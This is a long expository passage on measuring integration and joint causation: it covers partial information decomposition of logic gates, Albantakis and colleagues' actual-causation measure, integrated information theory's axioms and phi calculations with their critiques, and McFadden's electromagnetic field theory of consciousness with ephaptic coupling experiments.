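Information theory provides a measure that does not depend on the units of the effect. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts. Redundancy (*R*) is the information that both sources carry, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the information unique to each, and synergy (*S*) is the information that they carry only in combination. If the sources give *I*₁ and *I*₂ bits separately and *I*₁₂ bits together, then

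*I*₁ = *U*₁ + *R*,

*I*₂ = *U*₂ + *R*,

*I*₁₂ = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *R* + *S*.

If the inputs to an exclusive-or gate are two fair, independent coin tosses, knowing only one input leaves the output as uncertain as before, so *I*₁ and *I*₂ are both zero. The two inputs together determine the output, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total information is 1 bit, all of it synergy.

The output of an AND gate is on in one case out of four, so its uncertainty is ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3), or about 0.811 bits. Both inputs together remove all of it. If one input is off, the output must be off, but if that input is on, the output is equally likely to be on or off, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. On average half a bit remains, so each input alone removes about 0.311 bits.

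That leaves three equations with four unknowns, and something has to fix the redundancy. Williams and Beer's rule is to find how much each source tells about a particular outcome, keep the smaller amount, and average over the outcomes:

*R* = Σ *p*(*y*) min[*I*(*y*; *X*₁), *I*(*y*; *X*₂)].

Each input to the AND gate gives 1 bit about the outcome "on" and about 0.082 bits about "off", so *R* = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 ≈ 0.311. This is all the information that either input carries alone, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

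*Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports that an older measure, interaction information, gives the AND gate only 0.189 bits. Williams and Beer explain the difference by showing that interaction information is synergy minus redundancy, here 0.5 − 0.311. It can therefore be zero in a system where synergy and redundancy are both large but equal.

### Why measures of redundancy disagree

The weak point of this scheme is its rule for redundancy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, considered a device that copies two independent fair bits to its output. Each input determines a different bit of the output, so the inputs seem to share no information. Williams and Beer's rule nevertheless gives one bit of redundancy, because it compares the amount of information each input provides without checking whether it is the same information. Harder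 and colleagues proposed that the redundancy about such a copy should equal the mutual information between the inputs, which is zero here.

*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) goes further and argues that independent inputs never share information, since neither carries any information about the other. The AND gate would then have no redundancy and only 0.189 bits of synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument. If independent inputs share no information about a copy of both, and if computing something from that copy cannot create redundancy, then they share no information about the output of any gate.

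The AND gate suggests a reply. When both inputs are off, either one alone guarantees that the output is off, so the gate makes each a backup for the other even though the inputs are independent. This kind of redundancy is important in a study of causes because backup distinguishes overdetermination from joint causation. The measure of Harder and colleagues counts this redundancy, giving the AND gate 0.311 bits and the copying device none.

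That success does not extend to three inputs. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no decomposition can satisfy Williams and Beer's basic axioms and the copying rule without some part becoming negative. The counterexample uses three fair bits, any two of which determine the third, and a device that copies all three. Any two of the bits are independent, so by the copying rule they share no information. Three bits that share nothing should together provide 3 bits of information, but the output contains only 2. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proved a similar conflict without using the copying rule, so dropping that rule would not remove every conflict.

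The three equations imply that *S* − *R* = *I*₁₂ − *I*₁ − *I*₂, so any extra redundancy adds an equal amount of synergy. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) reported agreement only that the AND gate's redundancy lies between 0 and 0.311 bits. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) compared measures that give the gate's synergy as 0.19, 0.27 or 0.50 bits. They also showed that every decomposition without negative parts puts this synergy between 0.19 and 0.50 bits and gives exclusive-or exactly 1 bit. The AND gate therefore has some synergy, but less than exclusive-or, and the exact amount depends on a convention.

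### Synergy is not yet joint causation

A more basic problem is that one can calculate synergy from observations alone, so it can be high even when the sources have no effect on the target. Suppose that a hidden computer shows a 0 or a 1 on each of three screens, at random except that the number of 1s is always even. Someone who sees two screens can work out the third, but seeing only one gives no information about either of the others. The first two screens therefore have one bit of synergy about the third, which is the maximum possible. But changing what they show would not alter the third screen, because only the computer affects it.

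Even where there is a real gate, synergy does not show which variables are causes and which are effects. In an exclusive-or gate with fair inputs, the output and the first input together determine the second input, again with one bit of synergy, although neither causes it. Using earlier states to predict later ones would exclude this case. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) takes this approach and calls the resulting parts redundant, unique and synergistic causality. But time order does not exclude the hidden computer, which could light the third screen a second after the other two.

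Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, objects to an earlier method of this kind on the ground that no joint distribution is enough to reveal causes. He keeps the division into parts but, instead of information, measures the largest change in the average output that someone could produce by setting the inputs. He applies this method to systems ranging from logic gates to a language model. When a gate's inputs vary independently, observing an input gives the same probabilities as setting it, so the synergy of an AND gate does reflect its causal structure. That conclusion depends on knowing how the gate works, because the synergy figure alone could not justify it.

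Joint causation can also occur without synergy. In the earlier case of an input that stays on all day, the output follows the other input, which carries all the information. Synergy is zero, but the interaction contrast is still 1, because it includes what would happen if someone switched the constant input off.

This dependence on how often events occur persists under intervention. If each input is on with probability *p*, the synergistic part in Jansma's decomposition is 1 − *p* for an AND gate and *p* for an OR gate, so the two gates score the same at *p* = ½. When inputs are rarely on, turning on an AND gate usually takes two changes, while turning on an OR gate takes one.

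### The strength of an actual cause

Frequencies matter less if one starts from a single occurrence and looks for what caused it. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017; final version 2019) presents a measure for this purpose, based on principles from integrated information theory, whose Φ involves a similar test for whole systems.

The method begins with a causal network made up of a system's parts at one moment, its parts at the next moment, and arrows from the earlier parts to the later parts they affect. An experimenter sets the earlier parts to each possible combination of states in turn and records how likely each later state is. One row of the resulting table corresponds to what actually happened. In the paper's AND example, inputs *A* and *B* are both on, and then the output turns on.

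The next step compares probabilities. Let π(*y*) be the probability of the outcome *y* when all the inputs take every state equally often, and let π(*y* | *x*) be its probability when the experimenter holds the inputs in *x* at their actual values and lets the rest vary. The effect information is

ρ = log₂ [π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y*)].

An AND gate turns on in a quarter of all cases. When input *A* is held on, the gate turns on half the time, so *A* alone gives log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. When both inputs are held on, the gate always turns on, which gives log₂ (1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits.

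To test whether the pair does more than its members, one cuts it apart. In this small network, that means leaving one input in its actual state and letting the other vary as if it were disconnected. If several cuts are possible, the one that loses least counts, so that a pair cannot look unified merely because someone cut it in a clumsy place. The strength that survives the comparison is

α = log₂ [π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*) after the cut].

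For the AND gate, the cut lowers the probability of the output from 1 to ½, so the pair has an irreducible effect of 1 bit. An OR gate's output is on in three quarters of all cases and always on when either input is, so when both inputs are on, each alone has an effect of log₂ (4/3), or 0.415 bits. After the cut, the remaining input still guarantees the output, so the pair's irreducible effect is zero.

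Albantakis and colleagues then work backwards from the output to its cause. If an AND gate is on, both inputs must have been on, which had a prior probability of ¼. The link from the output to the pair therefore has a strength of 2 bits, while the link to either input alone has only 1 bit, so the pair is the cause. If an OR gate is on, three combinations are possible. The probability that *A* was on rises from ½ to ⅔, and the probability that both were on rises from ¼ to ⅓. Each is an increase of 0.415 bits. Albantakis and colleagues break the tie in favour of the smaller cause and allow an outcome only one cause, so the cause is either *A* or *B*, but which one is undetermined.

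With a single output, the only possible cut separates that output from all its inputs. The backward figure of 2 bits therefore measures how strongly the output depends on the pair as a whole, not how far the two inputs act together. The forward figure of 1 bit is closer to measuring joint causation, because it captures what the pair does beyond what its members do separately.

### Where the measures part ways

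The table compares the gates. Its synergy values are for fair, independent inputs and use Williams and Beer's rule for redundancy. The last two rows concern a single occurrence at each gate.

| | AND, both inputs on | OR, both inputs on | Exclusive-or, one input on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction contrast | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total information | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
| Synergy | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
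| Irreducible effect of the pair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Cause of the output | both inputs, 2 bits | one input, undetermined which, 0.415 bits | both inputs, 1 bit |

The three measures give different results for the OR gate. Its contrast is as large as the AND gate's but has the opposite sign, its synergy is the same, and its two inputs have no joint effect when both are on. Synergy and joint effect differ here mostly because synergy is averaged over all four combinations of inputs, including the one in which both are off. An OR gate stays off only if both inputs are off, so in that case they do act together, with an irreducible effect of 1 bit. Averaged over the four combinations, the pair's irreducible effect is a quarter of a bit for both gates.

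The measure for single occurrences best matches an account of joint causation based on events that actually occur. It gives the intended answer for the threshold-2 neuron and for its overdetermined counterpart at threshold 1. But it differs from the earlier counterfactual conditions on the device that signals whenever its inputs are both on or both off. Those conditions exclude the device, while Albantakis and colleagues count two active inputs as the joint cause of its signal, with a strength of 1 bit, because they compare what happened with the average of all the alternatives and not only with the absence of both inputs.

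### Overdetermined firing

This account explains the three-input neuron. With all three inputs on and a threshold of 2, each pair has an irreducible effect of 0.415 bits, while all three together have an irreducible effect of zero, because any two are enough to make the neuron fire. Albantakis and colleagues prove more generally that when a simple threshold neuron fires, its cause is a set of active inputs exactly as large as the threshold. If more inputs are active than necessary, it is undetermined which set was the cause.

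This recognises joint causation where removing single inputs could not, but it implies that only two of the three inputs caused the firing, with nothing to determine which two. That is strange, because all three did exactly the same thing. The problem grows with the number of inputs. If 150 are active and 100 are enough, there are about 10⁴⁰ equally good candidates for the cause, so there would be no definite answer about which parts of a brain form a whole. *What Caused What?* notes that some versions of the account by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid this by counting every active input as a separate cause, which restores a definite answer but no longer treats the inputs as acting jointly.

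The method also requires the probabilities for every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur in practice, so a complete analysis is admittedly feasible only for rather small systems. It weights all combinations equally, on the argument that how rarely an event happens should not change what it causes. This resolves half of the earlier puzzle about an input that stays on all day. However long *B* has been on, the pair remains the cause as long as *B* counts as a variable. But the method also allows fixed background conditions, and if *B* is one of them, *A* becomes the only cause. By design, the method does not cover how to choose the network, so the analyst still has to decide what counts as a cause and what counts as a condition.

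## Integrated information theory

Tononi's integrated information theory includes a rule for deciding which parts belong to a system and which are only background conditions. The rule is to pick, from all the candidate systems, the one that would lose most from a cut at its weakest point. Tononi arrived at it by starting from experience and asking what a physical system would have to be like to account for it, not by studying networks.

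The theory has gone through several versions. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current one and appeared in a journal in 2023. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) gives a later overview with a few changes.

### From axioms to postulates

In this theory, an axiom is a property that no conceivable experience could lack. Tononi and Boly test each axiom by trying to conceive of an experience without it. For integration, they imagine a flash and a bang that seem unrelated. Someone who experiences both at once has a single "flashbang" experience. If one person experienced the flash and another the bang, there would be two experiences, each of them whole. A sense of self is not an axiom, because people can conceive of experiences without one. According to Albantakis and colleagues, some people reach such experiences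 through meditation or drugs.

Besides the existence of experience itself, five properties pass. Each axiom then has a matching postulate about the physical system that underlies the experience.

| Property | Axiom: every experience… | Postulate: the physical system… |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is this specific one | selects one particular cause state and one effect state |
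| Integration | is a whole | does so as a whole, which separate subsets could not do |
| Exclusion | contains what it contains, neither less nor more | is one definite set of units |
| Composition | has a structure of distinctions and relations | has subsets with their own causes and effects, which overlap |

In integrated information theory, "physical" just means whatever an observer could manipulate and observe, so mass and charge matter only through what they do. To exist physically is to have cause-effect power, the capacity both to be changed by something and to change something. Requiring both has large consequences, and it departs from Plato's visitor from Elea, who required only one.

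Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axiom to postulate an "inference to a good explanation", to be judged by how much it explains and how simply. Because the step is not a deduction, other postulates might fit the same axioms. Exclusion is the most doubtful axiom. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider it a reasonable assumption but the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection.

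### The table of probabilities

One of the smallest systems in the theory's literature consists of two units, A and B, each of which copies the other's previous state at every step. Suppose each copies correctly with probability 0.982, the reliability Albantakis and colleagues gave the units in a larger ring of the same kind.

The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities, which an experimenter fills in by making the same interventions as for the measure of single occurrences.

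| State of A, B now | Next: off, off | Next: on, off | Next: off, on | Next: on, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| on, off | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.964 | 0.018 |
| off, on | 0.018 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| on, on | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.964 |

Suppose A is on and B is off. The intrinsic information that this state *s* carries about a possible next state *s*′ is

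*p*(*s*′ | *s*) × log₂ [*p*(*s*′ | *s*) / *p*(*s*′)],

where *p*(*s*′) is the probability of *s*′ averaged over all starting states. As before, the logarithm compares a probability with chance. The new factor in front of it, called selectivity, lowers the score when the system's influence is spread over many outcomes. The system "selects" the next state with the highest score. Here that is A off and B on, with 0.964 × log₂ (0.964 / 0.25) = 1.88. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit, because the weighting makes it different from an ordinary bit.

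A similar calculation identifies the earlier state that would have done most to bring about the present one. In this example, the value is again 1.88 ibits.

### The cut that loses least

Intrinsic information does not show whether a system is one thing, since two unconnected systems could have plenty of it between them. To find out, one cuts connections and puts random noise in their place. The integrated information for a given cut is

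*p*(*s*′ | *s*) × log₂ [*p*(*s*′ | *s*) / *p*(*s*′ | *s*) after the cut].

If the cut severs only the connection from B to A, A is equally likely to take either state next. The probability of the selected state falls from 0.964 to 0.491, a loss of 0.94 ibits. Severing both connections lowers the probability to 0.25, a loss of 1.88 ibits.

One measures a system's integrated information at the cut where the system is weakest. Tononi and Boly justify this by a principle of minimal existence, "nothing exists more than the least it exists". Taking the smallest loss would usually mean cutting off a single unit, because that severs few connections. One therefore divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut would sever if every unit were connected to every other. For the pair, this gives 0.94 ÷ 1 and 1.88 ÷ 2, which are equal. When cuts tie, one uses the cut with the larger undivided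 loss, so the pair has 1.88 ibits of integrated information. One also calculates the figure for causes and keeps the lower of the two.

Earlier versions of the theory used Φ for the quantity obtained from the weakest cut. In IIT 4.0, that quantity is called system integrated information (φₛ), and Φ stands for a sum calculated later.

The published ring has six units, each copying the one before it. The probability that all six copy correctly is 0.982⁶, or 0.897. The weakest cut divides the ring into two halves of three and severs two connections, which gives 0.897 × 2 × log₂ (0.982 / 0.5) ≈ 1.75. Albantakis and colleagues report 1.74. A ring of six is therefore no more integrated than a pair, and making the ring longer does not increase its integration.

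### Why one-way networks score zero

A cut can sever the signals that a part receives, the signals that it sends, or both. In the camera's flash circuit, the flash sends no signals back to the rest, so severing only that direction changes nothing and the loss is zero. Since φₛ is the loss from the cut with the smallest loss relative to its size, φₛ is also zero.

Integrated information is also zero for any feedforward network, however large, and for any network with even one unit that only sends or only receives. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) explain in *System Integrated Information* why they want this result. A unit that plays no part in determining the others' states does not belong to the system as the system exists for itself. The result therefore follows from intrinsicality and the requirement that whatever exists must both be affected and have effects. Someone who thought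 that either being affected or having effects was enough for existence would have no reason to use directional cuts.

Albantakis and colleagues show what this implies with three devices that each count eight coins before opening a gate. Each device has three on-off units and passes through an equivalent cycle of eight states. In two of the devices, the units form a single system with a φₛ of 2 ibits. In the third, unit A affects B and C but they don't affect A, so φₛ is zero and the device splits into two smaller systems. According to the theory, the devices therefore differ in experience although they do the same job. Critics have based a separate objection, the unfolding argument, on this result.

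### The exclusion rule

Most networks contain many overlapping sets of units with some integrated information. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest φₛ counts, and the theory calls this set a complex. The principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most", supports this postulate.

The smallest example that Albantakis and colleagues work through in full has three units, with A off and B and C on. Unit A alone has a φₛ of 0.06 ibits, A and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. A and B together have the highest φₛ, so they are the complex. C affects them only as a background condition, and the set of all three does not exist as a conscious system, even though its φₛ is positive. One then repeats the search among the remaining units until none are left.

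Marshall and colleagues built a network of eight units to show where the boundaries fall. Five of the units form a ring of strong connections, with weaker ones across it. If one builds this group one unit at a time, φₛ stays low for the first four, because some cut always avoids the strong connections. It rises when the fifth unit closes the ring and falls again if a sixth joins. The five units form a complex with a φₛ of 0.12 ibits. But a single unit with a strong connection to itself has the highest φₛ in the network, 0.49 ibits.

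Nobody has carried out this search on a brain. Albantakis and colleagues suggest, based on the brain's anatomy, that the highest-scoring part lies mainly in the back of the cortex, where specialised neurons form a dense lattice. The cerebellum consists of modules with little connection between them, so on this account it would break up into many small complexes. This would explain why its many neurons add so little to consciousness. The whole brain is integrated too, but if some part of it scores higher, the brain as a whole is not conscious.

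Barrett and colleagues point out that the rule requires all matter to belong to exactly one complex at any moment, so tiny complexes with almost no content fill space and time. They accept this as a form of panpsychism and do not think it counts against the theory.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has raised a more specific objection, that the theory conflicts with its own axiom of intrinsicality. If two separate complexes become connected strongly enough for the larger system to have more integrated information than either, each stops being conscious in its own right, although little inside it has changed. Whether something is conscious therefore depends on what surrounds it. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality requires independence only from an outside observer's point of view, not from outside matter. That reply makes the axioms consistent, but it makes intrinsicality a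 weaker requirement than "exists for itself" suggests.

### The quantity of consciousness

After using φₛ to identify a complex, the theory analyses its subsets, as the composition postulate requires. A subset that has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the complex contributes a distinction. When the causes or effects of several distinctions include the same units in the same states, those distinctions form a relation. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of every distinction and relation. The theory identifies the quality of an experience with the whole structure of distinctions and relations, and its quantity with Φ.

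φₛ and Φ can come far apart. The six-unit ring has a Φ of only 7.65 ibits, because none of its distinctions involves more than one unit acting as a cause. Albantakis and colleagues compare it with a lattice of six units that have more varied connections. The lattice has 24 of the 63 possible distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747 ibits.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a plain grid of logic gates, all switched off, can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough. Barrett and colleagues answer that Φ is a poor measure of "more consciousness". The grid's experience would never change, and according to the theory it would resemble an empty visual field and nothing else, not even a sense of time. This answer makes the result less absurd, but it gives up the claim that Φ measures the quantity of consciousness in any ordinary sense, and it still implies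 that the grid is conscious.

### Comparison with joint causation

Joint causation and integrated information theory both use interventions to compare what parts do together with what they do apart. In joint causation, the effect can occur outside the whole, as when two neurons together make a third fire. According to integrated information theory, those two neurons form a whole only if the effect comes back to them, in which case the third neuron can also belong to the whole.

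Neither joint causation nor integrated information implies the other, so integrated information is not just joint causation with a loop added. Every unit in the copying ring has exactly one input, so no event in the ring depends on two units acting together. The ring therefore contains no joint effect and would be an aggregate by the earlier definition. Yet its φₛ is 1.74 ibits, because a cut anywhere destroys some influence. The flash circuit has a joint effect but a φₛ of zero. Albantakis and colleagues make a similar point in a note, where they distinguish their notion of irreducibility from synergy and redundancy.

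This matters for the unity of experience. The argument from two unconnected halves supports only the requirement that nothing in the system be isolated, and a loop of copies meets that requirement without combining anything. A theorist who thinks that Mary's experience of the song, the wheel and the protesters needs an event that depends on all three will find no such event in a ring, and will probably find the lattice more convincing for reasons that φₛ does not capture. Φ captures them better, because subsets that act together increase its value.

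On other points, integrated information theory has answers that joint causation lacks. Joint causation yields many overlapping wholes, but the theory's exclusion rule leaves only one. The theory treats whatever lies outside the complex as a condition, so the distinction between causes and conditions no longer depends on how long an input has been on. We can also tell whether a whole exists without waiting for an effect, because the table of probabilities already contains what the present state would do.

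That last advantage depends on counting potential effects, which Manzotti refuses to do. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the consequences with five connected units. When all five are working and unit E is on, Φ is 10.79 ibits, and switching E off raises it slightly. If E is stuck off, the complex shrinks to the other four units and Φ drops to 3.31 ibits. Whether a silent neuron contributes to experience therefore depends on whether it could have fired, even though it is doing the same thing at that moment in either case. This difference is hard to accept on a view that counts only actual events.

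### Is there one correct formula?

If φₛ and Φ describe a real property of physical systems, the axioms should lead to a single formula that gives each system a single value. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that the previous version of the theory, IIT 3.0, met neither requirement. IIT 3.0 used a distance measure to compare probability distributions, and they found no reason within the theory to prefer that measure to several others.

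IIT 4.0 replaced it with the formula for intrinsic information, which its defenders say is the only one with three properties that the postulates require. In October 2025, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi revised the definition again in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They consider a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can switch the unit on and off, but without intervention it has only one possible next state, so they conclude that it makes no difference to itself. They therefore added the requirement that a system's current state allow more than one next state. They measure this with −log₂ *p*(*s*′ | *s*), which is zero when the next state is certain and sets an upper limit on φₛ. Tononi and Boly include the requirement in their overview.

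The revision lowers the pair's score in the worked example from 1.88 ibits to 0.05, because A and B copy so reliably that −log₂ 0.964 is only 0.05. Two units that copy each other perfectly have an integrated information of 1 in IIT 3.0, 2 in IIT 4.0 and 0 after the revision. There is a reasonable argument for the revision, but it is difficult to believe that the axioms dictate the formula when three readings of nearly the same axioms give different answers about whether the simplest loop is integrated at all.

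### Ties

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, found that IIT 3.0 often gave a single system many values of Φ. The calculation selects a maximum or minimum at several stages, and when candidates tied, the definition did not specify which to use, though the choice affected the result. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) had already described the problem. Hanson and Walker wrote a program that follows every tied option. It found 83 valid values for two connected gates, an AND and an OR, including zero. For a three-part model of the cell cycle in yeast, it found 244 values between 0 and 0.83, including the published value of 0.09. Out of ten published systems, only a pair of copying units had a unique value.

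IIT 4.0 includes rules for ties. Between tied causes or effects, one chooses whichever gives the system the most integrated information. If overlapping systems tie for the highest φₛ, they exclude each other, and the system with the next highest value takes their place. These rules deal with the objection in its original form, since they are meant to leave no choice that changes the result.

Ties also make the score jump. In the worked example, φₛ is 1.88 rather than 0.94 only because cutting one connection ties with cutting both. If A copied correctly with a probability of 0.981 instead of 0.982, the tie would disappear, the weaker connection alone would be the weakest point, and φₛ would halve to 0.94. This jump does not appear under the 2025 revision, because the new limit of 0.05 is lower than either figure, but others remain. For two units that copy correctly 80 per cent of the time,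 the revised score still drops from 0.64 to 0.43 when one of them becomes very slightly less reliable. Real neurons are never exactly alike, so exact ties may not occur in brains. If they don't, the published values for symmetrical networks are a poor guide to what irregular ones would score.

### Units, timescales and real matter

All these calculations depend on a prior choice of units and of how long a step lasts. In a brain, the units could be molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and a step could last a microsecond or a second. The choice can change Φ substantially. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016), using an earlier version of the theory, describes a network whose Φ is 0.215 at the level of its smallest elements and 0.639 when those elements are grouped into larger units.

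The exclusion rule also selects the units and timescale that give the complex the highest φₛ, provided that each larger unit is itself more integrated than anything inside it. The choice therefore does not depend on an observer, as physical grounding requires. Tononi and Boly say that larger units sometimes give the highest φₛ in systems small enough to check every grouping. However, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) lists other criteria that would be equally independent of an observer, and treats the choice among them as an open question.

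A search over all possible units also revives two of Barrett and Mediano's objections, which Barrett and colleagues repeated against IIT 4.0. One concerns quantities such as a neuron's voltage, which vary continuously and have no exact limits. The calculation gives every state equal probability, which is impossible over an unlimited range. Dividing the voltage into steps avoids this problem, but nobody has shown that φₛ stays finite as the steps become smaller, and if it doesn't, it has no maximum.

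The other objection is about memory. A table of transition probabilities assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. Barrett and Mediano imagine a number that goes up or down by one at random at each step, and an observer who records only whether it is above some threshold. If it is above, the chance that it will still be above at the next step depends on how far above it is, which the record omits. Filling in the probability would require knowing how likely each value is, and this has no definite answer because the values have no limit. Descriptions of the brain generally have this kind of memory. Because the theory requires comparing all descriptions, a single one for which integrated information has no definite value leaves the maximum undefined.

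Defenders can reply that the trouble comes from starting with the coarse description. Tononi and Boly assume that the universe consists of a finite number of smallest units that change in discrete steps. If so, there is a complete table of probabilities for these units, and one can use it to calculate the probabilities for larger units instead of estimating them from incomplete records. Φ would then have a definite value, even though nobody could ever compute it for a brain. As Barrett and colleagues put it, the quantities researchers have calculated from brain recordings are proxies for Φ, not approximations to it.

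The reply depends on the assumption about smallest units. Barrett and colleagues note that the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Space and time might be discrete at the smallest scale, but defenders of integrated information theory have not based their units on any such physics. Barrett and colleagues would rather rewrite the theory's mathematics for fields. They propose the electromagnetic field, with neurons providing the structure that gives it a complex shape.

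## Electromagnetic fields as the seat of integration

An electromagnetic field determines the electric and magnetic forces that would act on a charge at each point in space. Neurons produce such a field whenever ions cross their membranes, and electrodes on the scalp can record it. Around 2000, well before Barrett and colleagues suggested rewriting integrated information theory for fields, several researchers proposed that the brain's field is what is conscious. Susan Pockett, one of these researchers, identified experiences with certain patterns in the field. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023), her theory makes consciousness a by-product without effects. The biologist Johnjoe McFadden holds that the field also acts back on neurons, so his version is more likely to meet the requirement that consciousness have effects.

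### Integration in time and in space

McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's dictum that "information is physical". If so, integrated information must be in something that is physically integrated and that changes something else as a unit. McFadden argues that an AND gate does not meet this requirement. Its output depends on both earlier inputs, but a single output bit cannot record both, and the inputs may already hold new data by the time it appears. Therefore, no physical state contains the integrated information at any moment. McFadden calls this integration in time and compares it to the University of Oxford, whose offices jointly decide whom to admit through a chain of paperwork without forming one material object.

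McFadden thinks the same is true of neurons. When someone recognises a photograph of the actress Jennifer Aniston, the cells that processed her hair and eyes may have moved on to the next photograph before the last cell triggers the words "this is Jennifer Aniston". A neuron that responds to her face has only a firing rate, which can encode very little of what the viewer sees. The physical connections between neurons don't explain the integration either, because neurons are also connected to the rest of the body, and nobody is aware of everything in their body. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden applies the argument to integrated information theory, whose causal integration he also regards as integration in time.

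Fields, by contrast, integrate in space. The gravitational pull at any point on Earth depends on the Earth, the Moon and the Sun together, and the electromagnetic field at any point depends on all the charges around it. McFadden describes an AND gate based on such fields, in which two transmitters each oscillate or stay silent, and a receiver placed anywhere in their overlapping fields responds only when both oscillate. Because the signals overlap throughout the space, McFadden says the computation happens in space and at one moment. He concludes that consciousness is information in the brain's field and that "no computer that computes solely through matter will ever be conscious".

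Computers have electromagnetic fields too, so this conclusion needs a further premise, which McFadden (2025) supplies in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*. He points out that engineers take great care to stop the fields of a computer's components from affecting one another, so the fields do no computing. McFadden proposes a hybrid machine in which fields would influence the logic gates. As a possible precedent, he cites a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex evolved over 5,000 generations to tell two musical tones apart. Some of its components had no wires to the inputs or outputs, yet the chip worked worse without them, probably because they acted through their fields.

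The distinction between integration in time and integration in space is hard to maintain. Changes in a field also take time to spread. *The goo that binds us*, which defends field theories, puts the speed of these changes in the brain at 47 to 57 kilometres a second, so a change takes about two microseconds to travel ten centimetres. A modern logic gate switches in much less time. McFadden's complaint that one bit cannot record two inputs also applies to each point in a field, where the electric force has one strength and one direction that countless arrangements of charges could have produced. In McFadden's example of a television programme that a thousand phones can receive anywhere within range, each phone rebuilds the picture from a signal that arrives bit by bit, which is integration in time. If the information lies instead in the pattern across the whole field, different pieces of it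 are in different places, as they are in a group of neurons.

### How a field could affect a neuron

Neurons influence one another mainly through synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to the next. They also influence one another through the surrounding electromagnetic field, which researchers call ephaptic coupling. McFadden estimates that one neuron's disturbance of the field reaches only about 80 micrometres, a region containing at most about 200 neurons. When many neurons fire, their disturbances reinforce each other if the firing is in step and largely cancel if it is not. The combined field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of other neurons. These membranes contain channels that open in response to voltage, usually after a change of tens of millivolts. But McFadden cites evidence that a change of less than one millivolt can alter firing, and that the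 opening of a single channel may be enough to trigger a neuron already close to its threshold. The affected neurons in turn change the field.

This mechanism would explain why synchronous firing often accompanies conscious perception. In one experiment that McFadden cites, monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. Rhythms in the local field of the first two visual areas of the cortex matched what the monkeys perceived, but the firing of neurons there did not. McFadden takes these rhythms to be a sign of synchrony. He attributes unconsciousness during a seizure to neurons firing together across the brain, which leaves the field with almost no information about the outside world.

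The monkey experiment cannot separate the field from the synchronous neurons that produce it. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* makes the broader point that the evidence in general indicates some role for fields but doesn't prove that consciousness is in the fields rather than in the systems that produce them.

### The size of the effect

*Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays* puts the voltages outside cortical neurons at around 0.1 millivolts, which is why many neuroscientists consider their influence negligible. A 1951 experiment seemed to confirm this. Karl Lashley and colleagues put gold foil and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys to disrupt any electrical fields, and the animals' vision did not suffer. Hunt and MacIver (2026), who favour field theories, report in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* the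 later objection that the relevant fields permeate the whole tissue, so metal at the surface would not have stopped them.

More recent experiments have found that electric fields do affect neurons. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* describes how Anastassiou and colleagues recorded from up to twelve neurons at once. An electric field changed the voltage across the neurons' membranes by less than half a millivolt but still influenced when they fired, especially if it varied fewer than eight times a second. Fröhlich and McCormick applied fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre to slices of ferret cortex and sped up their slow rhythm. *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* reports their explanation that the field nudged many connected neurons at once. Fields in the living brain are about as strong, at 1 to 10 volts per metre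 according to *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts*.

The most direct test used the tissue's own field. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, cut slices of visual cortex in two, so that no synapse connected the halves, but left them touching. They triggered bursts of activity in one half at a chosen pace. The voltage fell from about 530 microvolts at the source to 6.7 microvolts 1.5 millimetres away, across the cut. Even so, in 10 of 16 slices the other half sped up or slowed down along with the first. The effect disappeared when they turned one half upside down, as expected if it depends on how the neurons line up with the field. In their computer model, connections within each half amplify the tiny change in voltage.

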